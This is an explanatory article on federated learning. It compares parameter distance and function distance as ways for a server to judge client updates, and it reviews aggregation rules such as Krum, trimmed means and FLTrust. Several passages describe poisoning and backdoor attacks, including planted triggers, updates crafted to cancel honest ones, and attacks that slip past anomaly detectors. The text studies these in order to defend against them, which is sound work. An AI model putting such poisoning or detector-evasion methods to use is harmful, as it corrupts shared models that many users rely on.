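# Parameter distance and function distance as ways of judging federated learning updates

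## Federated learning and the two ways to compare models

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into one model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), by 2019 Google was using federated learning for its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple was using it for its QuickType keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri".

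The server never receives the clients' data, so it has little more than the models themselves to judge whether a client has sent back a damaged or malicious one. It can measure how far the numbers inside one client's model are from those inside other clients' models, which is the parameter distance. Or it can run the models on the same inputs and measure how much their outputs differ, which is the function distance. Most detectors of bad contributions use parameter distance, although the model's behavior is what matters to anyone who later uses it.

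### One training round

A neural network computes its answers from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Even the small digit-recognition networks in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues had between about 200,000 and 1.7 million of them. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. In federated learning this happens in rounds:

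1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current global model, with parameters $\phi^t$ in round $t$.
2. Each client $i$ starts from $\phi^t$ and trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which change in the parameters would lower the loss fastest, moves a short step that way, and repeats. It ends with parameters $\theta_i^t$.
3. The client sends back its update, the difference $\Delta_i^t = \theta_i^t - \phi^t$.
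4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model.

In notation close to that of Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *FedMID*, the last step is

$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i^t, \qquad n = \sum_{i \in S_t} n_i ,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates to one particular parameter are +2, −1 and +1, the server moves that parameter by 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = +0.5. McMahan and colleagues named this rule federated averaging.

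Sending models back and forth is slow, so the method has clients take many training steps per round instead of one. With the MNIST collection of handwritten digits spread at random over 100 clients, a network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client took one step per round. It needed 20 rounds when each client made five passes over its data in batches of ten, about 300 steps. Each update is then the result of many steps, and the clients' parameters can drift further apart during a round.

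The size of a federation affects how much information a server can collect about each client. Avent and colleagues say that training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a population of millions or billions. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, so the server has no record of its past updates. A federation of hospitals or banks might have 2 to 100 members, most of which take part in every round.

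### Why honest clients differ

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes independently from the same distribution. If the server could assign all the examples to clients at random, each client's data would be a fair sample of the whole, and updates from honest clients would be similar. Real clients hold non-IID data, meaning that their datasets come from different distributions. For example, photographs of kangaroos come mostly from clients in Australia. People write the same word with different slants, houses look different from one country to the next, and two users may attach opposite labels to the same sentence. Some clients also have far more data than others.

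This slows training. When McMahan and colleagues gave most clients examples of only two digits, the network needed 229 rounds instead of 20.

Researchers seldom have a real federation to experiment on, so they cut up a public dataset and deal the pieces out to imaginary clients. The usual recipe draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose outcomes are lists of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, wrote it as

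$$q_i \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\, p),$$

where $q_i$ is client $i$'s list of class proportions, $p$ is the list for the population as a whole, and $\alpha$ controls the unevenness. A smaller $\alpha$ means more uneven data. With a very large $\alpha$ every client has the same mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client holds a single class.

Hsu and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients holding 500 images each. When five clients took part per round and each made one pass over its data, the accuracy of federated averaging fell to around 35% as the data became more uneven, compared with 86% for the same network trained on the pooled data. Hsu and colleagues avoided most of this loss by having the server carry over part of its movement from earlier rounds, a technique known as momentum, which kept accuracy above 75%. The lopsided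 updates evidently held a good deal of useful information, which a server would lose if it discarded them as abnormal.

Values of $\alpha$ are not directly comparable across papers. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to produce strong unevenness, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which fine-tunes language models across clients, counts 0.5 as severe. The formulas can also differ. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by proportions that sum to one, so with ten equally common classes each class gets $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA* gives every class the full $\alpha$. On a ten-class dataset, 0.5 in *Rethinking LoRA* is therefore equivalent to 5 in Hsu and colleagues' formula, and produces a much milder split than 0.5 would in theirs.

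The recipe also leaves out much of what makes real clients different. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, point out that it varies only how often each class occurs. It also needs one class label per example, which rules out tasks such as outlining the objects in a picture. They split Tiny-ImageNet, another photograph collection, among ten clients and measured how much the clients' images differed in visual features. A Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 0.55 on their scale, while a split that grouped images by visual similarity scored 9.70. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, adds that experiments with a fixed $\alpha$ often converge faster and more smoothly than real deployments, partly because they leave out very unequal client sizes and clients that join and leave. A detector that performs well on a Dirichlet split has therefore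 probably been tested on a narrower range of honest behaviour than it would encounter in use.

### Three kinds of bad update

Even without an attacker, a software bug can invert the pixels of every training image, a user can tap the wrong label, or a faulty connection can garble an update on its way to the server. In an ordinary data centre, an engineer could open the dataset and find the inverted images, but in federated learning the engineer cannot see the training data.

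Poisoning is deliberate. A malicious client can train on altered data, for instance with the labels swapped, or it can skip training and write whatever numbers it likes into the update. In untargeted poisoning the attacker wants the global model to get worse across the board, or never to settle. Plain averaging offers no protection against this, as a short argument in Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, demonstrates. Write $a_i$ for the weight $n_i/n$ of client $i$, and let $T$ be any change the attacker wants to impose on the global model. The malicious client $m$ sends

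$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{a_m}\Big(T - \sum_{i \neq m} a_i \Delta_i\Big).$$

The server multiplies this by $a_m$ and adds the other clients' weighted updates, which cancel and leave exactly $T$. The attacker has to know or guess what the others will send. Near the end of training, updates change little from round to round, so a guess based on the previous round can be close. The damage may last only a few rounds. With 100 equally weighted clients, the attacker must also multiply the desired change by 100, which tends to make the update conspicuously large. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that untargeted attacks on federated models usually require control of a large percentage of the clients in practice, and that a general loss of quality normally shows up in routine accuracy figures.

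A backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen trigger, is harder to notice. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model handles ordinary pictures well but calls a green car a bird when the mark is present. The trigger can also be a natural feature, so that the model mislabels every green car, marked or not. A backdoor barely changes routine accuracy figures, because almost no test pictures contain the trigger. The same survey cites an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors, using poisoned updates that looked and mostly behaved like honest ones.

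Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list honest clients with unusual data among the possible sources of "defective" updates, along with software bugs and attackers. A server that checks only for outliers can fail to distinguish between them. But if only one client has photographs of kangaroos, the model may be unable to learn what a kangaroo is from anyone else. Rejecting that client's update can therefore harm the model, as accepting a backdoor does.

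### What the server can measure

In each round the server holds the global model it sent out, the update from each participating client, and the number of examples each client reports. It can add an update to the global model and run the resulting client model on any inputs it has. It has no access to the client's data and cannot observe the training. It also cannot check the reported number of examples, and Han and colleagues suggest dropping the data-size weights so that an attacker with a large dataset cannot amplify a false update. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that the server can inspect individual updates only if the system does not use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the combined update but hides each client's share. Secure aggregation protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from directly comparing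 clients by either distance.

Where individual updates are visible, the parameter distance between clients $i$ and $j$ is by default the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their parameter lists:

$$d_{\text{param}}(i,j) = \lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (\theta_{i,k} - \theta_{j,k})^2}.$$

Both clients started from the same global model, so the distance between their updates, $\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_2$, is the same number.

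For function distance, let $f_i(x)$ be the output of client $i$'s model on input $x$, for example its list of probabilities for the ten classes. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, define the distance through the average squared difference between outputs:

$$d_{\text{func}}(i,j) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,\lVert f_i(x) - f_j(x) \rVert_2^2}.$$

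Here $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In practice the server estimates that average from a sample, its probe set. Function distance depends on the choice of $\mu$. Suppose a backdoored model and a clean one give identical outputs except on the one input in 10,000 that carries the trigger, where each assigns probability 1 to a different class. Their function distance is about 0.014 over all inputs, but over inputs that carry the trigger it is 1.41, the largest value possible for class probabilities.

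A photocopier shows how parameter distance and function distance can differ. Suppose someone copies a small drawing and then copies the copy, with the two zoom settings as the parameters. Zooming to 200% and then to 50% returns the drawing to its original size, as does copying twice at 100%. The parameter distance between these settings, (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), is about 1.12, but the function distance is zero for every drawing. Changing (2, 0.5) to (2, 0.6) moves the parameters by only 0.1, but it makes every drawing a fifth wider.

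Two neural networks can similarly have different parameters but identical outputs. Han and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the computation. Reordering the units in that layer, and their outgoing connections to match, changes the parameter list but not the outputs.

In federated learning, the clients begin each round from the same parameters, which makes comparing their parameters fairer than it would be if they had started from different ones. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate samples of 600 digits and averaged each pair's parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. So a common start keeps parameters comparable enough for averaging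 to work, which gives some reason to hope that distances between them are meaningful too. How meaningful they remain after hundreds of local steps on uneven data has to be tested by experiment.

The server already has everything it needs to compute parameter distance, and Krum and many other scoring rules rely on it. Function distance is closer to what users of the model will experience, but to measure it the server has to find suitable inputs without access to the clients' own. Function-based methods continue to appear. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026), for example, compares the activation patterns of client and global models to identify clients whose models process inputs differently.

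## How servers score updates by parameter distance

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published the main rules for scoring updates by parameter distance, and they still compare newer defences with these rules. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites several works from 2025 that use Krum or its extension Multi-Krum. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way.) The 2026 survey by Raj and colleagues lists both rules, along with the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and comparison with a model that the server trains.

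To compare them, suppose the model has one parameter, and six equally weighted clients send the updates 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 5.0. The first five are honest and average 1.22. The sixth raises the plain average to 1.85.

### Limits on the size of an update

The simplest rule considers each update separately. The norm of an update, $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2$, is the parameter distance between the client's model and the global model it started from. The server sets a limit $M$ and shrinks any longer update to that length, keeping its direction:

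$$\Delta_i \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2 / M)}.$$

With $M = 2$, the 5.0 becomes 2.0 and the average falls to 1.35.

The rule assumes that harmful updates are long. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, expect this when an attacker scales up an update so that it survives the averaging. The server could also reject long updates instead of shrinking them. But an attacker who knows the threshold $M$ will keep the update just below it, and either method will then leave the update unchanged.

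Sun and colleagues tested the norm limit on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round and an attacker in every round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 largely suppressed the backdoor and barely reduced accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose to do this alone, though adding a little random noise to the parameters helped. The useful range was therefore narrow. It also changes during training because, according to *FLAME* (2021), honest updates become shorter in later rounds, so its server recalculates the limit as training proceeds.

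### Medians and trimmed means

Other rules replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse two that treat each parameter separately in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median is the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. For the trimmed mean, the server discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 1.25, halfway between the two middle values, and the trimmed mean is 1.3 if the server drops one value from each end.

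To use the trimmed mean, the server has to choose a trimming fraction in advance that is at least the fraction of bad clients. The median doesn't require an estimate of that fraction. Both rules assume that honest values cluster and that bad clients are a minority.

Yin and colleagues prove how close the trained parameters come to the best possible ones. Let $n$ now be the number of clients, $N$ the number of examples each one holds, and $b$ the fraction of bad clients. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters, the error of the trimmed mean is at most about

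$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}},$$

and the median adds a further term of $1/N$. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 10% bad clients, both terms of the formula equal 0.01. Recruiting 900 more clients, with the same share of bad ones, cuts the second term to about 0.003 and leaves the first where it was. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on $b$, $n$ and $N$ for strongly convex losses, meaning bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point. The losses of neural networks do not have that shape. For them, the proof promises only that training passes through a point where the loss is nearly flat.

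The proof also assumes that all clients draw their examples from the same distribution and that extreme gradients are rare. (A gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter.) For the median, it assumes a limit on how skewed the gradients are, and for the trimmed mean, it makes the stronger assumption that large values become exponentially rare. Yin and colleagues distributed the MNIST digits at random among 40 machines and reversed the labels on 5% of the machines, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The machines with reversed labels sent values of moderate size, so the rules can help even when bad updates aren't extremely large, at least when the honest machines' data is IID.

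Handling parameters one at a time can lead to large errors in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if honest gradients satisfy only a general limit on their variance, the error of both rules can exceed that of the best robust estimators by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a network with 1.7 million parameters, that factor is about 1,300. The median can also erase what honest clients have learned. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every coordinate is zero, so the global model does not change.

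The geometric median treats each client's parameters as a single point. It is the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances to all the clients,

$$\sum_i a_i \lVert z - \theta_i \rVert_2 ,$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of client $i$. The plain average minimises the sum of *squared* distances, which gives far-off points a strong pull. Without the squares, a client's pull no longer grows with its distance. For the three updates above, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average.

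The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it in steps. It starts from a guess, gives each client a weight inversely proportional to its distance from that guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. To avoid dividing by zero, it raises any distance below a small minimum to that minimum. In the example, the server starts from the plain average of 1.85, and its next three guesses are 1.45, 1.36 and 1.30. The first step reduces the outlier's share of the weight from 17% to 3%. *FedSECA* (2024) uses this method for comparison and also stops after three steps.

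In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) chose the geometric median partly for privacy. Each step in computing it is a weighted average, so a server can use secure aggregation to compute it without seeing any client's parameters, though this takes about three times as much communication. Clients must follow the protocol during these extra steps, even if the models they submit are corrupt.

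The method tolerates corrupt clients with a combined weight $c$ below one half. If $z$ is the exact geometric median and $w^*$ the best possible parameters, Pillutla and colleagues show that

$$F(z) - F(w^*) \;\le\; \frac{4L}{(1-2c)^2}\ \max_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert \theta_i - w^* \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $F$ is the average loss, so this bound concerns how well the model performs. Because $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve in any direction, parameters close to the best ones must have a low loss, though parameters far from them may have a low loss too. The bound also depends on the distance from $w^*$ to the furthest honest client, which can be very large when data is non-IID. The paper's proof that training converges assumes identically distributed data and a least-squares model.

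### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced Krum, which picks one client's update and discards all the others. The server needs an upper limit $f$ on the number of bad clients among the $n$ that took part. For each update it finds the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_2^2 ,$$

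where $N_i$ is that set of neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the global model. In the example $n = 6$ and $f = 1$, so each score uses three neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29 |
| 1.1 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.11 |
| 1.3 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.6 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14 |
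| 1.6 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 5.0 | 1.6, 1.3, 1.2 | 11.56 + 13.69 + 14.44 = 39.69 |

Krum picks 1.1.

Two attackers working together can defeat the seemingly simpler rule of adding up each update's squared distances to all the others. Suppose one sends 101 instead of 5.0 and the other, a seventh client, sends 17.85, which is then the average of all seven updates. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server would choose 17.85. Krum ignores the most distant updates and would still choose 1.1.

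Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, which guarantees that a bad update with the lowest score has at least one honest neighbour. At most $f$ of its $n - f - 2$ neighbours are bad, so at least $n - 2f - 2 \geq 1$ are honest. Its score is also no higher than any honest client's score, which is limited by the distances between honest clients. This limit holds because an honest client has $f + 1$ non-neighbours, at least one of which is honest, and every neighbour, good or bad, is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest clients therefore limit how far a winning bad update can lie from the honest ones.

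Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a theorem about gradients. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the average loss. The theorem assumes that honest clients send independent estimates of $g$, all drawn from the same distribution and correct on average. Let $\tau$ be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an estimate from $g$, let $h = n - f$ be the number of honest clients, and let

$$\eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2h + \frac{2f\,\big(h - 2 + f(h-1)\big)}{h - f - 2}} .$$

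If $\eta(n,f)\,\tau < \lVert g \rVert$, then Krum's choice $K$ satisfies

$$\langle \mathbb{E}K,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{\eta(n,f)\,\tau}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)\lVert g \rVert^2 \;>\; 0 .$$

The theorem guarantees that the chosen vector points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, whatever the bad clients send. It also limits the vector's length.

The condition on noise is strict. For six clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.1, so the noise must be less than a quarter of the gradient's length, and for 100 clients and ten attackers it must be less than 5%. If the five honest numbers in the example are noisy readings of a true gradient of 1.22, they meet the condition, but the theorem guarantees only that the chosen number will be about 0.27 or more on average. Larger batches help, since four times as many examples halve the noise. But as training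 approaches a low point of the loss, the gradient shrinks and the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, and they note that attackers can exploit the noise there.

Federated clients also differ from the theorem's clients in that they send the result of many training steps on their own data. When that data is non-IID, their updates do not come from one distribution and may not be correct on average, so the theorem does not apply.

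Even where the theorem applies, it is not directly about the model's behaviour. The scores would still be 0.09 and 39.69 if the one parameter in the example affected every output of a network, or none of them. The theorem depends on behaviour only through $g$, the slope of the loss averaged over all the training data, and a backdoor that affects few inputs barely changes that average.

Krum also wastes the work of all but one honest client. Blanchard and colleagues suggested selecting an update and removing it from the list, repeating this $m$ times, and averaging the selected updates. They also mentioned a version that needs less computation, in which the server scores all the updates once and averages the $m$ best, but they left open whether it was safe. Bareilles and colleagues call this second version Multi-Krum. They report that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum, and that in published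 comparisons it is more robust and faster to train. With $m = 5$ in the example, Multi-Krum drops only the outlier and returns 1.22, the average of the honest updates.

Bareilles and colleagues describe their paper as the first to prove that Multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a bound for a close variant. They compare the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates with the honest updates' spread, meaning their average squared distance from that average. The robustness coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the first to the second. For 100 clients and ten attackers, their formulas place it between about 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m = 90$. Like Krum's guarantee, this one concerns distances between vectors. It does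 not require identically distributed data, but it weakens as honest clients differ more, because a wider spread allows a larger error.

The number of neighbours used in each score can change which update Krum picks. Bareilles and colleagues use one more neighbour than the original paper. In the example, Krum would pick 1.2 with four neighbours instead of three.

### Comparing directions

An attacker can make an update as long or as short as it likes, but turning it in another direction makes the attack less effective. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, therefore compare updates by cosine similarity,

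$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. This is still a form of parameter distance. If both updates are first scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

Their method, FoolsGold, is meant for an attacker who joins under many false identities, known as sybils. In one of their tests, ten honest clients each held a single digit of MNIST, and two sybils trained on 1s labelled as 7s. The finished model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold assumes that sybils with a common goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients, whose data differs. The server proceeds as follows:

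1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far, which smooths out the randomness of single rounds.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these sums, and notes each client's highest value.
3. It reduces the similarity counted against a client when the other client in the pair has a higher maximum. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
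4. It gives each client a weight of one minus its highest remaining similarity, and scales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It stretches the weights towards 0 and 1 with a logarithmic formula, and cuts off anything outside that range.

For example, suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. Step 3 lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.09. After step 4, the honest client has a weight of 1 and each sybil has a weight of about 0.06. Step 5 reduces the sybils' weights to zero.

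A very close neighbour therefore improves an update's chances under Krum but reduces its weight under FoolsGold. This makes FoolsGold useful where attackers outnumber honest clients, and it needs no estimate of the number of attackers. It stopped an attack by 990 sybils on ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, and Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with another defence. Adding up past updates also requires the server to recognise returning clients, which is easier with hospitals than with phones, although the main experiments did not add up past updates.

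Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a reference of its own. The operator collects a small, clean training set, called the root dataset, of perhaps 100 examples. In each round the server trains the global model on it just as a client would, which produces a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

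$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big).$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages the results, using the trust scores as weights. Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and the clients send (3, 4), (0.5, 0) and (−30, 40). Their trust scores are 0.6, 1 and 0. Rescaling turns the first two into (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and their weighted average is (0.85, 0.3). The third has no effect, despite its length, because its trust score is 0. Rescaling also enlarges short updates, on the theory that short updates are more likely to be honest.

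FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but it assumes that the root dataset resembles the clients' data closely enough for honest updates to point in roughly the same direction as the reference update. On one MNIST split, the model's error stayed at 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. Plain averaging had the same error with no attack.

The accompanying theorem is weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are. It allows any number of malicious clients, but it again bounds the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones. It assumes a strongly convex loss, a single local training step, and client and root data from the same distribution. The bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of root examples, so for a neural network and 100 examples it would be very loose even if the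 assumptions held.

The server in FLTrust uses its labelled root dataset only to compute the reference update, whose direction and length are both measured in parameter space. It could also run every client's model on the inputs in that dataset and compare the outputs.

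## Why equal parameter changes can have unequal effects

A model's outputs depend on how its parameters work together, so large changes to two parameters can cancel out, while a small change that nothing cancels can alter the outputs a great deal. Grosse (2022), in a set of lecture slides titled *Neural Net Training Dynamics*, warns that the Euclidean distance between two networks' weights "isn't very meaningful" because the networks are complicated nonlinear functions.

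Two parameters are enough to show this. Take a network with a single hidden unit:

$$f(x) = a\,\max(0,\,bx).$$

The unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight $b$, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies what is left by its outgoing weight $a$. Suppose that $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and that $b$ is positive. The output is then $abx$. Since the average of $x^2$ is 1/3, the function distance between $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ is

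$$d_{\text{func}} = \frac{|ab - a'b'|}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

| Start $(a, b)$ | End $(a', b')$ | Parameter distance | Function distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 0.25) | 3.09 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.141 | 0.121 |
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.141 | 0.006 |
| (100, 0.01) | (100, 0.151) | 0.141 | 8.14 |
| (100, 0.01) | (100.141, 0.01) | 0.141 | 0.0008 |

Both starting points give the same function, $f(x) = x$. The longest move has no effect on it. The other four moves are equally long, but the largest of their effects is 10,000 times the smallest. A server with a norm limit of 0.15 would accept these four unchanged but shorten the longest move. The shortened move would change the function, ending near (1.146, 0.964), at a function distance of 0.06 from the start.

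### Changes that leave every output the same

The move from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) is a rescaling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a ReLU unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the unit's input) by any positive number $\alpha$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, leaves the network's function unchanged. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* that the two sets of parameters can be arbitrarily far apart. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, for example, the pair (1, 1) becomes (0.001, 1,000), about 999 away.

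Gonon and colleagues also found that rescaling can affect pruning. They deleted the smallest parameters of an image classifier and retrained the rest, which worked well on the network as originally trained. But when they randomly rescaled the network's units before pruning, which left its outputs unchanged, the same procedure deleted different parameters and accuracy dropped sharply.

The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. Suppose a network has two hidden units, with incoming and outgoing weights (1, 2) for the first and (3, −1) for the second. Its parameters are (1, 2, 3, −1), and for positive $x$ it outputs $2x - 3x = -x$. Swapping the units changes the parameters to (3, −1, 1, 2). The outputs stay the same, but the parameter distance between the two networks is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10. A server that averaged their parameters would get (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5), which outputs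 $2x$ instead of $-x$.

The $n$ units in a layer can be ordered in $n!$ ways. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) multiplies these numbers across the hidden layers to get a minimum number of equivalent arrangements, which has 750 digits for two hidden layers of 200 units each.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all of a language model's parameters takes more computing resources than most clients have, so many federated systems use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The client keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, the client sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

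The model uses only the product of the two factors, and many pairs of factors have the same product. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

$$BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A).$$

*FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with $r = 1$ in which different factors have the same product. One client ends with $B = 2$ and $A = 0.5$, and another with $B = 1.5$ and $A = 2/3$. Both products are 1, but the factors are 0.53 apart. *GPart* (2026) notes that the scaling factor can also be negative. The factors (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) have the same product but are 4.12 apart, and if the server averages them, both become zero and the correction disappears. With a larger $r$, clients can also put the columns in different orders. *LEAN* (2026) points out that two clients with identical data could each learn a perfect adapter, and averaging their factors could still produce a useless one.

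In ordinary training a single optimiser handles both factors, so the ambiguity does little harm. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, argue that this changes once clients send the factors to a server. They propose that any aggregation rule must give the same result when a client's $(B, A)$ is replaced with $(BG, G^{-1}A)$. Krum, the median and the other rules based on parameter distance generally fail this requirement if the server applies them to the factors.

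A server that only wants to compare clients can avoid the problem by measuring the distance between the products. It doesn't have to build the large matrices to do so, because

$$\lVert B_1A_1 - B_2A_2 \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(B_1^\top B_1\, A_1A_1^\top) + \mathrm{tr}(B_2^\top B_2\, A_2A_2^\top) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(B_1^\top B_2\, A_2A_1^\top).$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two corrections. Every trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) on the right side involves only $r \times r$ matrices. Averaging is harder than comparing because the average of several products usually needs factors with more than $r$ columns.

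This ambiguity may matter even when all clients start a round from the same $B$ and $A$. Zhang and colleagues had each client rotate its factors to line up with the previous global ones before sending them. The rotation does not change the client's own product $BA$, so it can help only by improving the average. Their method outperformed other federated LoRA methods when fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large and Llama 3-8B, which suggests that some of the difference between clients' factors came only from how they represented their corrections.

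Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Align Before Aggregation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with eight clients and measured how well the space spanned by the rows of each client's $A$ matched that of the global reference, with 1 meaning a perfect match. After ten rounds, the median score was well below 1 even when all clients used the same $r$. When $r$ varied strongly between clients, many scores were below 0.5. Multiplying $A$ by an invertible matrix doesn't change the space its rows span, so a client that only re-expressed the same correction would still score 1. The low scores are therefore evidence that the clients' corrections had moved in different directions.

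### Direction decides the effect

Even where no two parameter changes cancel exactly, some directions affect the outputs much more than others. For a small change $\delta$ to the parameters $\theta$,

$$f(x;\theta + \delta) \approx f(x;\theta) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. Squaring the change in the outputs and averaging over the inputs gives

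$$d_{\text{func}}^2 \approx \delta^\top M \delta, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big].$$

Grosse derives this formula and its counterpart for probabilities, in which $M$ becomes the Fisher information. If $M$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, function distance would be proportional to parameter distance for small changes. In the two-parameter network, $J(x) = (bx,\ ax)$ and

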